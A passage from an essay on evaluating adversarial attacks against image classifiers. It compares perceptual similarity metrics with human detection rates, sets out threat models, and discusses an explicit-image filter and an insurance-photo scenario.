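Measures of image quality also give conflicting results. The next table lists the scores that Shaar and colleagues computed for attacks made with a ResNet-50 guide model, alongside their detection rates from eight people. PSNR is a logarithmic version of the mean squared pixel error, and higher values mean smaller changes. FID compares the statistics of a set of attacked images with those of ordinary images, and lower values mean the two sets are more similar.

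| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Flagged by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffAttack | 23.31 | 0.757 | 0.124 | 49.0 | 43.0% |
| GI-FGSM | 25.86 | 0.718 | 0.323 | 95.8 | 80.8% |
| P2FA | 26.92 | 0.765 | 0.232 | 121.1 | 88.5% |

DiffAttack made the largest pixel changes, about 17 grey levels per value, but people noticed it least. It had the best LPIPS and FID scores but the worst PSNR. P2FA had the best PSNR and SSIM, but people flagged it most often.

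Many papers now report several measures together. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used nine. Among seven attacks, OPS had the best score on NIQE, which measures how natural an image looks without comparing it to the original, and the worst on FID and a multi-scale version of SSIM. Reporting all nine makes it harder to choose a flattering one, but it does not show which measure matches what people see.

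Dai and colleagues also compared attacks at equal success rates. At an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, projected gradient descent looked cleaner than stronger attacks but succeeded only 32% of the time. The stronger attacks could reach 32% with smaller budgets, and at those budgets they scored better on the reported measures. The researchers acknowledge that these measures are not human perception and call studies with people the natural next step.

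Other 2026 papers differ in how much they infer about human perception from similarity scores. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), on medical images, uses SSIM to assess the "perceptual impact" of its attacks. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026), on detecting where an image came from, reports a median SSIM of 0.978 and LPIPS of 0.006 for its successful attacks at 2/255. It adds that any claim about human perception would need a separate evaluation, which is the more defensible reading of such scores.

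### Three threat models

An adversarial example is usually defined as an input that someone designed to make a model err. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* points out that this definition does not require the attacker to avoid being noticed, though researchers often assume it does. If adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, adversarial examples for people would be impossible by definition, because changing a person's answer means changing what that person perceives.

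Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what real attackers would need. They distinguish five sets of permitted actions, which reduce to three threat models for images:

| Threat model | What the attacker may do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unnoticed changes | Alter a given image so that people cannot tell it from the original | Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case |
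| Changes that preserve content | Alter an image visibly, as long as it still shows what matters | Illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Unrestricted inputs | Submit any image, sometimes with the condition that it must look genuine or carry a message | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Most defence papers assume that the attacker starts from a randomly chosen image and can change its pixels only slightly. This setup is closest to the unnoticed-changes model. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product or service in which an attacker would have to stay within that limit. For example, viewers of a pirated boxing match accept cropping or a wide border, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that subtlety can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery,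 and that small perturbations may be worth studying for reasons other than security.

LPIPS approximates the unnoticed-changes model. A large sticker on a stop sign preserves the content but may exceed any reasonable LPIPS budget. For unrestricted inputs, there may be no original image to compare against. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) had this problem with NatADiff, an attack that generates a new picture from a class name. NatADiff's LPIPS score compares two different pictures of the same kind of object, so it doesn't measure whether anyone would suspect the generated one.

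### An automated filter with no human viewer

Croce and colleagues built an automatic filter for sexually explicit pictures that finds the most similar picture in a labelled collection and copies its label. When it measured similarity with ordinary CLIP, the filter caught 91.6% of explicit pictures, but only 4.2% after an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With an adversarially trained CLIP, it caught 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after. The attacker knew the network but had not seen the labelled collection.

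Nobody is there to notice the perturbation when the filter checks the picture, so detection rates and just noticeable differences are irrelevant. The attacker only needs the picture to remain explicit to the people who see it later. Raters should therefore judge the content. They should see the attacked pictures without the originals, mixed with unaltered ones, and say whether each is explicit or that they cannot tell. The filter's "safe" label is correct if raters no longer see explicit content, but if they still do, the filter has failed, however obvious the alteration is.

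This makes the 75.0% an optimistic estimate of the filter's security. It covers only changes of up to 8 grey levels, while a real attacker could also crop the picture, tint it or add a border. A test for this setting should let the attacker use any change that doesn't alter the raters' judgement.

### An image checked by a person without the original

Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to assess photographs of damaged cars, and a clerk looks at each photograph before the insurer pays. The clerk has never seen the original, so distance from the original matters only if it makes the photograph look suspicious. A photograph with an even warm tint could be far from the original and still pass as one taken in evening light, while a much smaller change could reveal the attack if it left a visible pattern.

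Experimenters need to measure how well people detect alterations when they see one image at a time, with unaltered photographs mixed in so that d′ can be calculated. The procedure in SCOOTER is a good starting point, but participants should have the clerk's usual time and instructions. Gilmer and colleagues note that what people notice depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

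The reliability of a warning also depends on the share of images that are attacked. Zhao and colleagues' participants flagged 27.4% of attacked images at 8/255 and 6.9% of clean ones. If a clerk did equally well on 100,000 photographs, 100 of them attacked, the clerk would catch about 27 attacks and wrongly flag about 6,900 genuine photographs. Only about one warning in 250 would be correct. An insurer might well tell the clerk to flag fewer photographs, which would let more attacks through.

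The clerk also judges the damage. An attack that makes a scratch look like a dent could mislead both the clerk and the classifier, and their agreement would make the claim look more credible. Besides testing whether participants detect the change, experimenters would therefore need to ask them what damage they see and compare their answers with those of people who saw the unaltered photographs.
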